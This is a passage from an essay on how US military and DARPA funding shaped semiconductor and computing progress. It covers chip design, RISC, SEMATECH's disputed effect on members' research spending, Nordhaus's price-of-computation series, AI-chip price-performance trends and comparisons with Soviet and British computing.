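The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for long-term research, instead began a project in the late 1970s on very large scale integration, meaning chips with many thousands of components. According to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025), the project funded research on computer architecture, manufacturing and the whole cycle of designing and testing a chip. Most of the best-known results came from universities.

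Designing a chip had required detailed knowledge of the factory that would make it. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox simplified the job by writing the circuit layout rules as multiples of one length, λ, which depended on the factory's precision. A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ from the next one. When a factory halved λ, the same drawing produced a chip with a quarter of the area. Students could learn these rules in one course and use them for several generations of manufacturing.

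Researchers who designed chips still needed a factory to make them. In 1979 Xerox organised a shared production run for several universities. DARPA turned that experiment into a regular service that researchers could rely on when it set up MOSIS, the Metal Oxide Semiconductor Implementation Service, in 1981. MOSIS put designs from many groups on the same wafer. If a production run cost $50,000, for example, fifty designs could share it for $1,000 each.

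Some of the research reached the market within a few years. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) traces Sun Microsystems, which made powerful desktop computers, to DARPA-sponsored research by Forest Baskett and Andy Bechtolsheim. It also lists Silicon Graphics among the companies that commercialised federally funded technology. Jim Clark, the company's founder, had designed a 3D graphics chip at Stanford University with DARPA's support.

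DARPA also paid for work at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, on the reduced instruction set computer, or RISC. Most processors of the 1970s had many complicated instructions that took different amounts of time. A RISC processor has a small set of simple instructions, most of which take a single cycle, so they are easier to overlap in a pipeline. It also needs less control circuitry, which leaves room on the chip for fast storage. Sun based its processors on the Berkeley design, and a group from Stanford founded the processor company MIPS. In Britain, engineers at Acorn Computers, encouraged by the Berkeley papers, designed the first ARM processor, whose descendants now run most mobile phones.

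DARPA did not start this line of research. In the 1970s, IBM had used its own money to build the 801, an experimental computer based on similar principles. But IBM was slow to sell the idea, while the universities published their designs and trained people who later started companies. The defence money probably helped the technology spread sooner and more widely. This is similar to what happened with von Neumann's computer at Princeton, and very different from VHSIC.

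The National Research Council warns that benefits like these are difficult, perhaps impossible, to quantify. The companies that used the research still had to spend large amounts on development, factories and marketing. Much of the research funding's benefit also came through the people it trained. From 1973 to the late 1990s, federal agencies paid for roughly 70 percent of university research in computer science, and much of that money supported graduate students. The number of doctorates in the subject rose from 19 in 1966 to more than 900 in 1995. But some of the federal money came from civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation, so defence deserves only part of the credit.

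DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion, was closer to VHSIC in having specific military goals. DARPA wanted a driverless vehicle, an intelligent assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. It funded research on vision and speech, along with new parallel machines such as the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 very simple processors. The research was useful, but it did not produce the general machine intelligence that DARPA hoped to build into all three systems.

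### SEMATECH

In the 1980s American chipmakers lost much of their market to Japanese competitors. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 1987 that this could threaten national security. Defence orders alone could no longer sustain an American chip industry, so the board and other experts argued that the Pentagon should support the commercial industry its suppliers depended on.

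That year leading American chip companies formed SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", to do joint research. It soon had fourteen members, including IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments. The budget was about $200 million a year, of which DARPA paid up to $100 million. DARPA's maximum share was slightly more than VHSIC's average annual cost, but this time the money was for manufacturing methods that would work equally well for civilian chips.

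One of SEMATECH's first priorities was to help its members narrow the lines on their chips from 0.8 to 0.25 microns. It did not design or sell chips itself. Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Small companies complained about the fees; for a firm with sales of $20 million, the minimum was 5 percent of revenue. Members also sent about 220 of the 400 technical staff to SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, for six months to two and a half years.

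SEMATECH originally planned for its members to share what they knew about manufacturing. But they competed in many of the same markets and were unwilling to give away their most valuable methods. SEMATECH therefore moved towards paying the companies that made chip-making equipment, because a better machine could help every member without any of them revealing how its factory worked. Spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget.

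Three members questioned the new direction and left, LSI Logic and Micron in 1992 and Harris in 1993. The equipment programme also did not always work as intended. Mowery notes that members did not consistently buy the machines they had helped to develop, and that some important American equipment makers still left the business.

American companies regained market share in the early 1990s, and SEMATECH has often received part of the credit. Mowery is sceptical. Japanese manufacturers were in trouble for other reasons, and new chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan were buying a lot of American equipment, so the timing alone is not enough to separate these causes.

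### The dispute over SEMATECH's effect

In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, the economists Irwin and Klenow (1996) examined how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. They considered two possible effects. SEMATECH might have raised the members' total spending by committing them to research that they would otherwise have left to others, because anyone could benefit from it. Or it might have lowered their spending by saving them from all doing the same work.

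In their model, a member's effective research, RE, depends on its own research, RI, and the total that all members pay into SEMATECH, RS. The government matches each dollar they pay in:

RE = RI + 2θRS.

Here θ is the value to a member of a dollar of SEMATECH's research, relative to a dollar of its own. Suppose one kind of research can fully replace the other, and fourteen equal members each contribute 1 percent of their sales. RS is then 14 percent of one member's sales. The member can cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales and keep its effective research unchanged. Including its dues, its total spending falls by (28θ − 1) percent of sales.

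Irwin and Klenow compared six SEMATECH members with other firms in a sample of 71, using data from 1970 to 1993 and controlling for lasting differences between firms, firm age and industry-wide changes in each year. They found that SEMATECH reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. One of their estimates is a fall of 1.53 percent of sales, which in the model gives a θ of about 0.09. Each dollar of dues would then have replaced about $2.50 of a member's own research. They concluded that SEMATECH had mainly reduced duplication, and that companies had enough reason to pay for that without a subsidy.

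Kenneth Flamm, the historian of early computers, and Qifei Wang challenged this in *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), pointing out that sharing research can also lead companies to spend more. Suppose two companies each need $30 million of preliminary research before a $10 million project that would bring in $35 million. Neither will go ahead alone, because it would lose $5 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $25 million and makes a profit of $10 million. Their combined research spending rises from nothing to $50 million, even though they avoid all duplication. A fall in spending would not settle whether the subsidy was justified either, since research can be worth more to society than to the company that pays for it.

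Flamm and Wang also found problems in the data and the published results. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Irwin and Klenow had reported one estimate as a fall of 1.04 percent of sales, when it should have been about 0.01 percent. Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. Many of their estimates still showed members spending less, but the size of the fall changed with the method and the choice of firms, and the margins of error were often very large. The evidence for a reduction is therefore weak, and the figure of $300 million is not reliable.

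The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that its members contributed more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before. This shows that they valued the research, but not that they needed the government to get started. The subsidy may have helped them to cooperate for the first time, or they might have formed a smaller consortium without it.

Neither study measured how fast chips improved, which matters more for the long-term trend. In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a plan to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology. It also helped chipmakers and their suppliers draw up shared roadmaps, so that a new lens, coating and etching machine would be ready at about the same time. If this kept bringing each new generation forward, it would be a growth effect, and it would have continued after the defence money stopped.

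### Transistors, lithography and graphics chips

DARPA's research money continued to contribute to commercial chips, including through a type of transistor called the FinFET. In an ordinary transistor, the voltage on an electrode called the gate switches the current in the channel beneath it on and off. As manufacturers made the channels shorter, more current leaked through when the transistor was supposed to be off. A FinFET's channel is shaped like a thin upright fin, with the gate around three sides, so the gate can shut off the current much more effectively.

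Blessing traces the FinFET, a fin-shaped transistor, to university research that DARPA began funding in 1996. The leading group was at Berkeley, and its papers acknowledge DARPA's support. But Digh Hisamoto, one of the group's researchers, had already described a similar transistor in 1989 while working for the Japanese company Hitachi. Intel started selling processors with FinFETs in 2012, and had to work out for itself how to make them by the billion. DARPA probably sped up the FinFET's development, but it is hard to say by how much.

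Defence research also helped with lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. The smallest feature that a machine can print is roughly

k × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the rest of the process. According to *DARPA IMAGE*, DARPA worked with universities and companies on the lens materials and light-sensitive coatings that manufacturers needed to go from a wavelength of 248 nanometres to 193. With everything else equal, this made features 22 percent narrower and allowed about 65 percent more components in the same area. That is less than one doubling, though manufacturers later used the same wavelength to print much smaller features.

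Industry paid for more of the work on the next big reduction in wavelength, to extreme ultraviolet light. Livermore and Sandia, two weapons laboratories, had useful experience with the optics. In 1997 a group of companies led by Intel began paying them and a civilian laboratory to develop the technology for chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML eventually turned it into a commercial machine, at great expense.

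Graphics chips also developed with a mix of public and commercial money. According to the National Research Council, several defence agencies supported Ivan Sutherland's early work on virtual reality in the 1960s. A few companies started their own research but found that products were many years away. DARPA and the National Science Foundation kept funding university research until the entertainment industry could use it. By the 1990s video games were paying for rapid improvements in graphics hardware.

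Programmers wanted to use graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. Researchers at Stanford had been studying stream processing, in which a computer applies one short program to a long series of data items. Because the items are largely independent, many small processors can work on them at once. A graphics chip already does this with the points and pixels of an image. In 2004 Ian Buck and his colleagues at Stanford published Brook, a language that let programmers write general stream programs for graphics chips. DARPA sponsored the work, along with the Energy Department and several companies, including the graphics-chip makers Nvidia and ATI.

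Buck joined Nvidia, where he led the development of CUDA, the software that made its graphics chips practical for scientific computing and later for artificial intelligence. Defence money therefore helped develop the programming method, but people who bought video games had paid for most of the improvement in the chips. Nvidia was already supporting the Stanford research and might well have developed something like CUDA without DARPA, although perhaps later.

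### Defence chip policy to 2026

As a chip buyer, the Pentagon had come to depend on companies' commercial decisions. In 2004 it set up a programme to obtain chips from a trusted American factory and signed a ten-year contract making IBM the only supplier. IBM sold its chip factories in 2015 to GlobalFoundries, which took over the contract. In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided to stop developing chips with features below 12 nanometres, a nominal size manufacturers use to label each generation. As Blessing explains, the Pentagon could then no longer rely on the programme for the most advanced chips.

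Some defence analysts expected the military to become more influential again. In *The Death of Moore's Law*, Fritze, Cheetham and colleagues (2016) argued that the markets for computers and phones were becoming saturated, so manufacturers would turn to specialised products. The Pentagon, which would pay extra for performance, might then be "in the captain's chair" for its own needs. They recommended that the Pentagon help develop ways to stack chips, because they thought industry would not do so without an obvious mass market. Artificial intelligence soon provided a very large commercial market for advanced chips, including stacked memory.

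In 2017 DARPA began the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, which has led to at least fifty research programmes on manufacturing, security and hardware for artificial intelligence. Total Pentagon funding for research on microelectronics with both military and civilian uses also grew, from $531 million in 2022 to $1.1 billion in 2023, according to McKinsey figures reported in Heckmann's *Microelectronics Funding Surge Shows Onshoring Progress*. American chip companies spend roughly $60 billion a year on research and development, so even the 2023 figure is under 2 percent of that.

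The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided much more money, but most of it was for civilian industry. Of the $52.7 billion for semiconductors, about $39 billion was for building and equipping factories in the United States. The act's aims included national security, jobs and the supply of chips to other industries. In 2024 the Pentagon used $3 billion of the funding for Secure Enclave, a programme in which Intel would make advanced chips for defence and intelligence agencies.

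In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money, $5.7 billion, came from an industrial subsidy, the CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received. The other $3.2 billion came from Intel's Secure Enclave award. The deal therefore gave Intel little money beyond what the government had already promised.

Military demand is now a very small share of the chip market, usually estimated at 1 or 2 percent. Purchases this small would add little to manufacturing experience. If costs fall by 25 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, as in the calculation for the first integrated circuits, removing 2 percent of that output would raise costs by about 0.8 percent. By the same method, removing the government's orders in 1965 would have nearly doubled costs.

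## Did progress slow as the military share of the market fell?

The American government bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962 and about a tenth of those sold in 1978. If the growth rate of computing depended on the military's share of the market, improvement in price-performance should have been fast at first and then slowed permanently. The longest series for checking this is Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of a calculation from 1850 to 2006.

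### How Nordhaus priced a calculation

Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person working by hand, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War only added, so he compared these by addition time. For computers up to about 1975 he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also accounts for memory, the length of the numbers, and input and output time. For later computers he used benchmarks, which time a machine on a set of programs.

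The cost of a calculation includes the cost of owning the machine and the cost of operating it. For ownership, Nordhaus allowed 10 percent a year for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year. A $10,000 computer would therefore cost $2,000 a year to own, or $1 an hour. He divided the total hourly cost by the machine's speed and adjusted for inflation.

He then fitted a trend line to 235 observations, allowing its slope to change in 1945 and every ten years after that:

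ln(cost) = a + b × year + c₁ × (years since 1945) + c₂ × (years since 1955) + …

Each "years since" term is zero before its date, so the slope in any decade is b plus every c whose date has passed. Before 1945 the slope is b alone, which Nordhaus estimated at −0.006, a fall in costs of 0.6 percent a year. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so costs may not have fallen at all. Adding c₁, which is −0.445, gives a fall of 45 percent a year from 1945 to 1955. Nordhaus's search for the most likely date of the break gave 1944, but the data could not clearly distinguish 1944 from the years around it.

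### Testing the wartime break

The data from before 1945 are poor. Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the prices and speeds reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of the early machines' speeds differ by up to a factor of three. But an error of that size, spread over the forty years before the war, would change the yearly rate by less than three percentage points, and the break is about sixteen times as large.

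A contest in Tokyo in 1946 is also some evidence that office calculators really had improved very little. An abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan in four of the five events.

A more serious worry is that Nordhaus changed his measure of performance at about the same time as the break. If Knight's formula overstated the performance of electronic computers, the change could have created a false jump. But for machines from 1900 to 1978, computing power on Nordhaus's scale grew at almost the same rate as the speed of addition, so a series based on addition alone would also show the break.

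Nordhaus also checked whether errors had built up as he joined one measure to the next. A colleague had a Dell personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and Nordhaus put the times into a formula by Moravec:

computing power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8).

The result was 470 billion times the speed of a person. The joined-up series gave 410 billion for the same machine, which is close for a series that spans more than a century of changing measures.

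The break is real, but its cause is harder to establish. The earliest vacuum-tube machine in the data dates from 1942, and most of the early electronic machines were also military-funded, so no statistical test on this series can separate the effects of electronics and military money. NCR's pre-war experiments are one reason not to give the military all the credit.

The war also increased computing speed more than it lowered the price of calculations. The median machine of the 1940s was about 94 times as fast as the median machine of 1900 to 1939, but its calculations were only 3.6 times cheaper. Calculations became more than thirty times cheaper between the 1940s and the 1950s, when Cold War projects and the first commercial computers came into use. This is also why the break is easy to miss on a chart like Kurzweil's, which plots only the general rise over the century.

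### The government's share and the rate of progress

The table shows Nordhaus's rates alongside the government's share of American integrated-circuit sales. The shares up to 1978 come from Mowery. The 1987 figure comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our Endangered Industrial Base*, which reported that the armed forces were buying 3 percent of the semiconductors produced. This figure counts devices instead of dollars and leaves out civilian agencies, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

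| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Time for cost to halve | Government share of chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | No integrated circuits yet |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 100% in 1962 |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 36% in 1969, 20% in 1974 |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 10% in 1978 |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | About 3% in 1987 |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | Below 10% |

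Until 1985, progress slowed as the military share of the market fell. The federal government also bought a smaller share of the most powerful class of computers, down from more than 40 percent in 1972 to slightly more than 13 percent in 1980, by Mowery's figures. After 1985, costs fell faster than ever, although the military share stayed small. This weakens the argument, reasonable in 1985, that computing was losing momentum because the military was becoming a minor customer.

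This counts against the idea that the military's share sets the growth rate, but there are too few decades to measure the relationship. If we take the share for 1965 to 1975 to be 28 percent, the average of the 1969 and 1974 figures, the correlation between share and growth rate over the three decades from 1955 is 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Adding the decade from 1985 changes it to −0.15, so whether military buying looks very helpful or slightly harmful depends on a single data point. Anything else that declined steadily from 1955 to 1985 would also correlate about as strongly with the growth rate over the first three decades.

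The slowdown itself is also uncertain. The changes of slope in 1955 and 1965 are well within the margin of error. For the change in 1975, a loss of 15 percentage points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 30. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear. Nordhaus could not determine when or why the slowdown happened.

The size of the later acceleration depends on how economists measure prices. Nordhaus estimates that the price of computation fell by 57.5 percent a year from 1990 to 2002, but he cites two studies of personal computers in the 1990s that found falls of only 37 and 38 percent. He thinks part of the gap arises because a modern computer also includes disk drives, preinstalled software and other components that do not get cheaper as quickly as calculation. If the lower figures are right, prices fell about as fast in the 1990s as in the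 1960s. That would still be difficult to explain if progress depended on the military's share of the market, which had fallen by more than nine-tenths.

### A smaller share of a much larger market

The share can fall while military spending rises. Multiplying Mowery's shares by total sales gives government purchases of integrated circuits of $4 million in 1962, about $149 million in 1969 and $241 million in 1974, before a fall to about $208 million in 1978. Consumer prices rose by more than three-quarters between 1969 and 1978, so purchases fell by about a fifth in real terms. But chips had become so much cheaper that the government was almost certainly buying more of them.

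Defence spending on research and software grew as well. Federal funding for computer science research rose from $180 million in 1976 to $960 million in 1995, in constant dollars. The defence share fell from almost 70 percent to slightly more than 40 percent over roughly the same period, so the amount from defence about tripled. Mowery's rough data also suggest that the Defense Department's spending on software rose more than thirtyfold between 1964 and 1990, after inflation, although by the early 1990s defence accounted for a shrinking share of the software industry's revenue.

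The military's share of the market is the better guide to the effect of procurement, which works through the learning curve. Total military spending matters more for research, because a research result costs the same to produce whatever the size of its market. The decades of fast progress that Nordhaus found are therefore better evidence against a lasting effect of military purchases than against a lasting effect of military research.

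Total defence spending does not match the growth rates closely either. The slowest decade, 1975 to 1985, included the first years of the Reagan administration's military build-up. The fastest decade included the end of the build-up and the cuts that followed. Heinrich writes that many of Silicon Valley's military contractors struggled when defence markets started to shrink in the late 1980s. Research can take ten years or more to reach products, so money spent in the slow decade may have contributed to the fast one. DARPA's work on chip design and simpler processors would fit that explanation. But if we can choose any delay, we can make almost any history of spending fit six growth rates.

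Kurzweil's second model, in which the growth rate is proportional to total spending on computation, also fits the data poorly. American semiconductor sales rose more than eightfold between 1960 and 1977, or about fourfold after inflation, while the yearly fall in the cost of computing roughly halved.

### The arrival of personal computers

Nordhaus's slow and fast decades may have more to do with the kinds of computer people were buying. The median machine in his data for the 1980s was only twice as fast as the median for the 1970s and had half as much memory, because the data had shifted from large computers towards small ones, including the Apple and IBM personal computers that appeared from 1976 onwards.

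A shift like this can distort the trend in both directions. Early personal computers were cheap but weak, so progress looks slow while they are replacing larger machines in the data. Once most of the data come from small computers, the trend fully reflects the rapid improvement of their microprocessors. From 1975 to 1995, costs fell by an average of 48 percent a year, close to the 45 percent of 1945 to 1955. Nordhaus also compared the median machines of successive decades. By that method the slowdown is milder, with costs falling 29 percent a year between the 1970s and the 1980s.

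If this explanation is right, progress did not really slow as the military share of the market fell, and part of the apparent acceleration after 1985 was a recovery from a distortion in the data. Progress would then have been fairly steady over twenty years in which the government went from buying about a fifth of all chips to buying very few.

Personal computers could also have caused some real acceleration. They sold in far larger numbers than mainframes, which gave chipmakers more manufacturing experience and more revenue to spend on the next design. Mowery adds that they created the first mass market for packaged software, which gave people another reason to buy a computer. Military buyers had given makers of integrated circuits similar experience and revenue in the early 1960s, but by the 1980s they were too small a part of the market to do so again.

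### Price-performance since 2000

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching scores on industry benchmarks to the prices of central processing units, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary computers. It reports rates in base-10 logarithms, so we multiply them by 2.3 to compare them with Nordhaus's. On that basis, the cost of computing on these chips fell by 45 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 21 percent from 2005 to 2015 and only 3 percent from 2015 to 2022.

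The last figure is an average of four tests with conflicting results. On one, which measures how quickly a chip finishes a single task involving fractional numbers, performance became more expensive. Without that test, the average fall is about 9 percent a year. In their summary, Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s and not earlier, but their estimates show a clear one after 2005. In a shorter article on the results, Hampton (2023) mentions a slight slowdown around 2010.

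The earlier date has a good engineering explanation. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When that stopped being true, clock speeds stalled, and designers had to put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that a program can split up. By then, military demand had been a small part of the market for two decades. Progress can evidently slow by half without any large change in the military's share, so the slowdown of 1975 to 1985 is even weaker evidence that the falling share was responsible.

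Graphics chips have kept improving faster. Coyle and Hampton used data on them from Epoch AI, which researches trends in artificial intelligence. If the rates they report are also in base-10 logarithms, costs fell by about 33 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 19 percent a year from 2015 to 2022.

Newer studies focus on the chips companies use for artificial intelligence. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined 102 of Nvidia's chips from 2007 to 2025. They found that a dollar bought 41 percent more 16-bit performance each year, or 34 percent on a logarithmic scale. They did not adjust prices for inflation, which would raise the rate by a few points. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) looked at whole systems from 2019 to March 2025 and found that performance per dollar improved by 36 percent a year. Their total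 performance grew much faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year, but about two-thirds of that growth came from spending more on each system.

The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI, covers chips sold between 2023 and 2025, weighted by how much customers spent on them. Performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, still gives this rate.

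| Type of hardware | Period | Logarithmic rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central processing units | 2000–2005 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| Central processing units | 2005–2015 | 21% | 3.3 years |
| Central processing units | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
| Graphics chips | 2006–2015 | 33% | 2.1 years |
| Graphics chips | 2015–2022 | 19% | 3.7 years |
| Nvidia data-centre chips, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 34% | 2.0 years |
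| AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 31% | 2.3 years |
| AI chips, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | 40% | 1.7 years |

The estimates for AI hardware are close to Nordhaus's rates for 1955 to 1975, when the government was a major customer, and about half his rate for 1985 to 1995, when it was a minor one. The AI estimates mostly use the maximum speeds that manufacturers advertise, which real programs seldom reach. They also cover only the fastest-improving part of the market, and ordinary processors have improved much less.

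These rates measure hardware alone. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten each year. That fall reflects better software and smaller models as well as cheaper chips, so it can't be compared directly with Nordhaus's series.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures also show that spending can rise quickly over a short period without much progress. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, spending on the AI chips in its data rose about sevenfold, while price-performance improved only about 6 percent a year. Most of the money went on a chip that Nvidia had already designed, and whose price fell only slightly. Price-performance then roughly doubled within a year as customers moved to the next generation. A sudden rise in military orders could have had the same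 delayed effect in the 1950s, but the delay would not be visible in ten-year averages.

The military seems to have lost influence over what manufacturers improve because its share of the market is small. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits in each number, while AI programs can use 16 bits or fewer. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit performance on Nvidia's best data-centre chips peaked in 2022 and then fell, while 16-bit performance kept rising. AMD, which supplied the chips for Livermore's El Capitan, has continued to serve buyers who need 64-bit performance. Its best chip of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic.

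## What happened in countries with different military demand?

Much else changed in the United States while the military's share of the market fell, so it helps to compare countries too, though this is also a rough test. During the Cold War the Soviet Union had very large armed forces and few civilian customers for computers, while Japan had small armed forces and a great many civilian customers. Britain was somewhere in between.

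We can't treat this comparison as an experiment, because the countries also differed in wealth, economic system and what their companies already knew how to make. They also weren't independent of each other. All three bought or copied American technology, and the United States restricted what it sold to the Soviet Union. A country that copies the leader will improve at about the leader's pace, whatever its own government buys. So we can learn from national histories which countries reached the frontier and how far behind the others were, but much less about what kept the frontier moving.

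### The Soviet Union

Soviet engineers started well. According to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), they began work on their first stored-program computer, the MESM, in 1948 and had it running in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC and before any other country in continental Europe had such a machine. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to manufacture a computer in series. Its engineers also followed American military projects, and tried to buy ENIAC's documentation and eventually ENIAC itself. *Military Roots* adds that a handbook by ERA, the American codebreakers' contractor, seems to have been important to the development of Soviet ideas after a Russian translation came out in 1952.

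The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970, while American factories made about 16,000. For 1955 to 1969, the totals were 5,200 and 90,000. The CIA pieced the Soviet figures together from fragmentary reports, but Soviet production from 1955 to 1969 would have to be about seventeen times the estimate to match American production.

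Soviet computers were also less advanced. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which each country first delivered equivalent civilian products:

| Product | American lead |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |

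We can use dates like these to estimate how fast Soviet computing improved. Soviet industry took about 21 years to get from the MESM in 1951 to its first copies of IBM's System/360 in about 1972. Western industry took 16 years to get from EDSAC in 1949 to System/360 in 1965, so the Soviet pace was about three-quarters of the Western one. After that, the Soviet lag in mainframes stayed at seven or eight years for two generations, so Soviet mainframes were improving about as fast as IBM's. This calculation is crude because it depends on a few machines and ignores their price and reliability.

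Weak civilian demand explains part of the lag. American computer makers could draw on a large office-machine industry whose salesmen already sold businesses cash registers and punched-card equipment. The Soviet Union had no equivalent industry, and until the early 1960s its planners gave the computer industry only enough resources to meet scientific and engineering needs.

Soviet factories also had little reason to help their customers, because managers earned rewards for meeting production targets, not for service after delivery. Users often had to install and repair computers themselves, and the changes they made could stop a computer from running programs written for other machines of the same model. Another CIA report found that fewer than 10 percent of enterprises had introduced computerised management systems after two decades. It cited poor equipment and service, but also noted that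 these systems threatened managers' ability to manipulate the information they reported.

Secrecy made the problem worse. Mowery writes that the American armed forces were more open about early computers than their Soviet and British counterparts. According to the CIA, Soviet organisations knew so little about each other's projects that they duplicated a lot of work.

Goodman argues that the Soviet armed forces could have insisted on the resources needed to close the computing gap with the United States, but that this was not near the top of their priorities. If so, the Soviet case is weak evidence that heavy military demand is not enough to produce good computers. One of the Soviet armed forces' main computers, the M-20, used vacuum tubes, and its transistorised successor did not appear until late 1964. American manufacturers had essentially replaced their vacuum-tube machines by the early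 1960s.

Soviet weapons designers tended to avoid complex systems that needed advanced computers, and they compensated for unreliable parts. Their long-range missiles carried three computers each, in case one failed, while the American Minuteman carried one. The Soviet armed forces put less pressure on computer makers than their large budget suggests.

### Copying IBM

Soviet industry tried to build its own family of compatible computers, the Ural series, in the mid-1960s. The machines were hard to program and badly suited to business data, and Goodman doubts that factories made more than 1,000. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 computers by 1970, and a huge amount of software was available for them. The Soviet Union and its allies therefore decided to copy the design. Their computers, known as Ryad, used the same instructions as IBM's so they could run the same programs.

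Soviet engineers still had to design the circuits and work out how to manufacture them. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* reported that the project was at least three years late because good components were scarce and production methods were outdated. Copying also tied the Soviet bloc to IBM's future designs, and CIA analysts expected the lag to grow. The United States did not let the Soviet Union buy its most advanced computers. According to Time, it blocked the sale of a $13 million Control Data computer that Soviet officials said they wanted for weather forecasting.

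What the Soviet Union could not copy was the experience of making chips in large numbers. An American market-research firm estimated that companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. If cumulative output differed by the same factor, and costs fell by 25 percent with each doubling, then

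cost with 100 times less output = 0.75^(−log₂ 100) ≈ 7 times as high

cost with 1,000 times less output = 0.75^(−log₂ 1,000) ≈ 18 times as high.

Wellman (1989) cites a Soviet institute director who put the domestic price of Soviet microprocessors at ten times the price elsewhere (*A Chip in the Curtain*). The close match with the learning-rate estimate is partly luck, because Soviet planners set prices and the learning rate comes from American chips of the 1960s. Still, low volume alone could explain a very large difference in cost. Military and scientific orders were too small to give Soviet factories the experience that their competitors gained from selling to a wider market.

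### Britain

Britain had large electronic computing machines before the United States did. During the Second World War, its codebreakers built a machine called Heath Robinson to attack the German Army's teleprinter messages. It compared two paper tapes, one carrying the message and the other the key, but the tapes were hard to keep in step and the mechanical parts often broke down. The next machine, Colossus, used electronic circuits instead of the key tape.

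The first Colossus began work in 1943 with 1,500 vacuum tubes. A later version had 2,400, and ten of these were running by the end of the war. *Military Roots* describes Colossus as much smaller than ENIAC but comparable in technology and function. Colossus was working two years before ENIAC.

A British military programme produced Colossus, an important machine, years early, but secrecy then prevented most of the spillover. The government kept Colossus secret until the mid-1970s. It shared the details with the US Navy's codebreakers, who apparently built close copies, but British manufacturers had no published design to work from. Some of the knowledge did spread through people such as Max Newman, who had led the group behind the machines and set up a computing laboratory at Manchester University after the war. But the design of Cambridge's EDSAC was based on the US Army's open project, not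 on Colossus.

British companies began selling computers early anyway. In February 1951 Ferranti delivered its first, based on a Manchester design, a few weeks before Remington Rand delivered the first UNIVAC. Later that year the catering company J. Lyons began running calculations for its bakeries on LEO, a computer it had built for its own use. Lyons had no military customer in mind, so LEO is good evidence that a business could want a computer enough to pay for one. However, Lyons based LEO on EDSAC, so LEO too drew on the US Army's work.

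Goodman ranks Britain as a strong second to the United States in the early 1950s. By the mid-1960s the American lead over every other country was overwhelming. In semiconductors, differences in how the British and American governments spent their money may be part of the explanation. Franco Malerba found several such differences in a 1985 study that Mowery quotes.

American support was much larger, especially in the 1950s, and better timed for chipmakers. The United States was expanding its missile and space programmes in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when companies were learning to make integrated circuits, while Britain was gradually retreating from such programmes. Malerba also considered American policy more flexible. American research contracts put more emphasis on development, while Britain and the rest of Europe favoured research and sent a larger share of the money to government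 and university laboratories. Most of the resulting European projects were unconnected to any commercial product.

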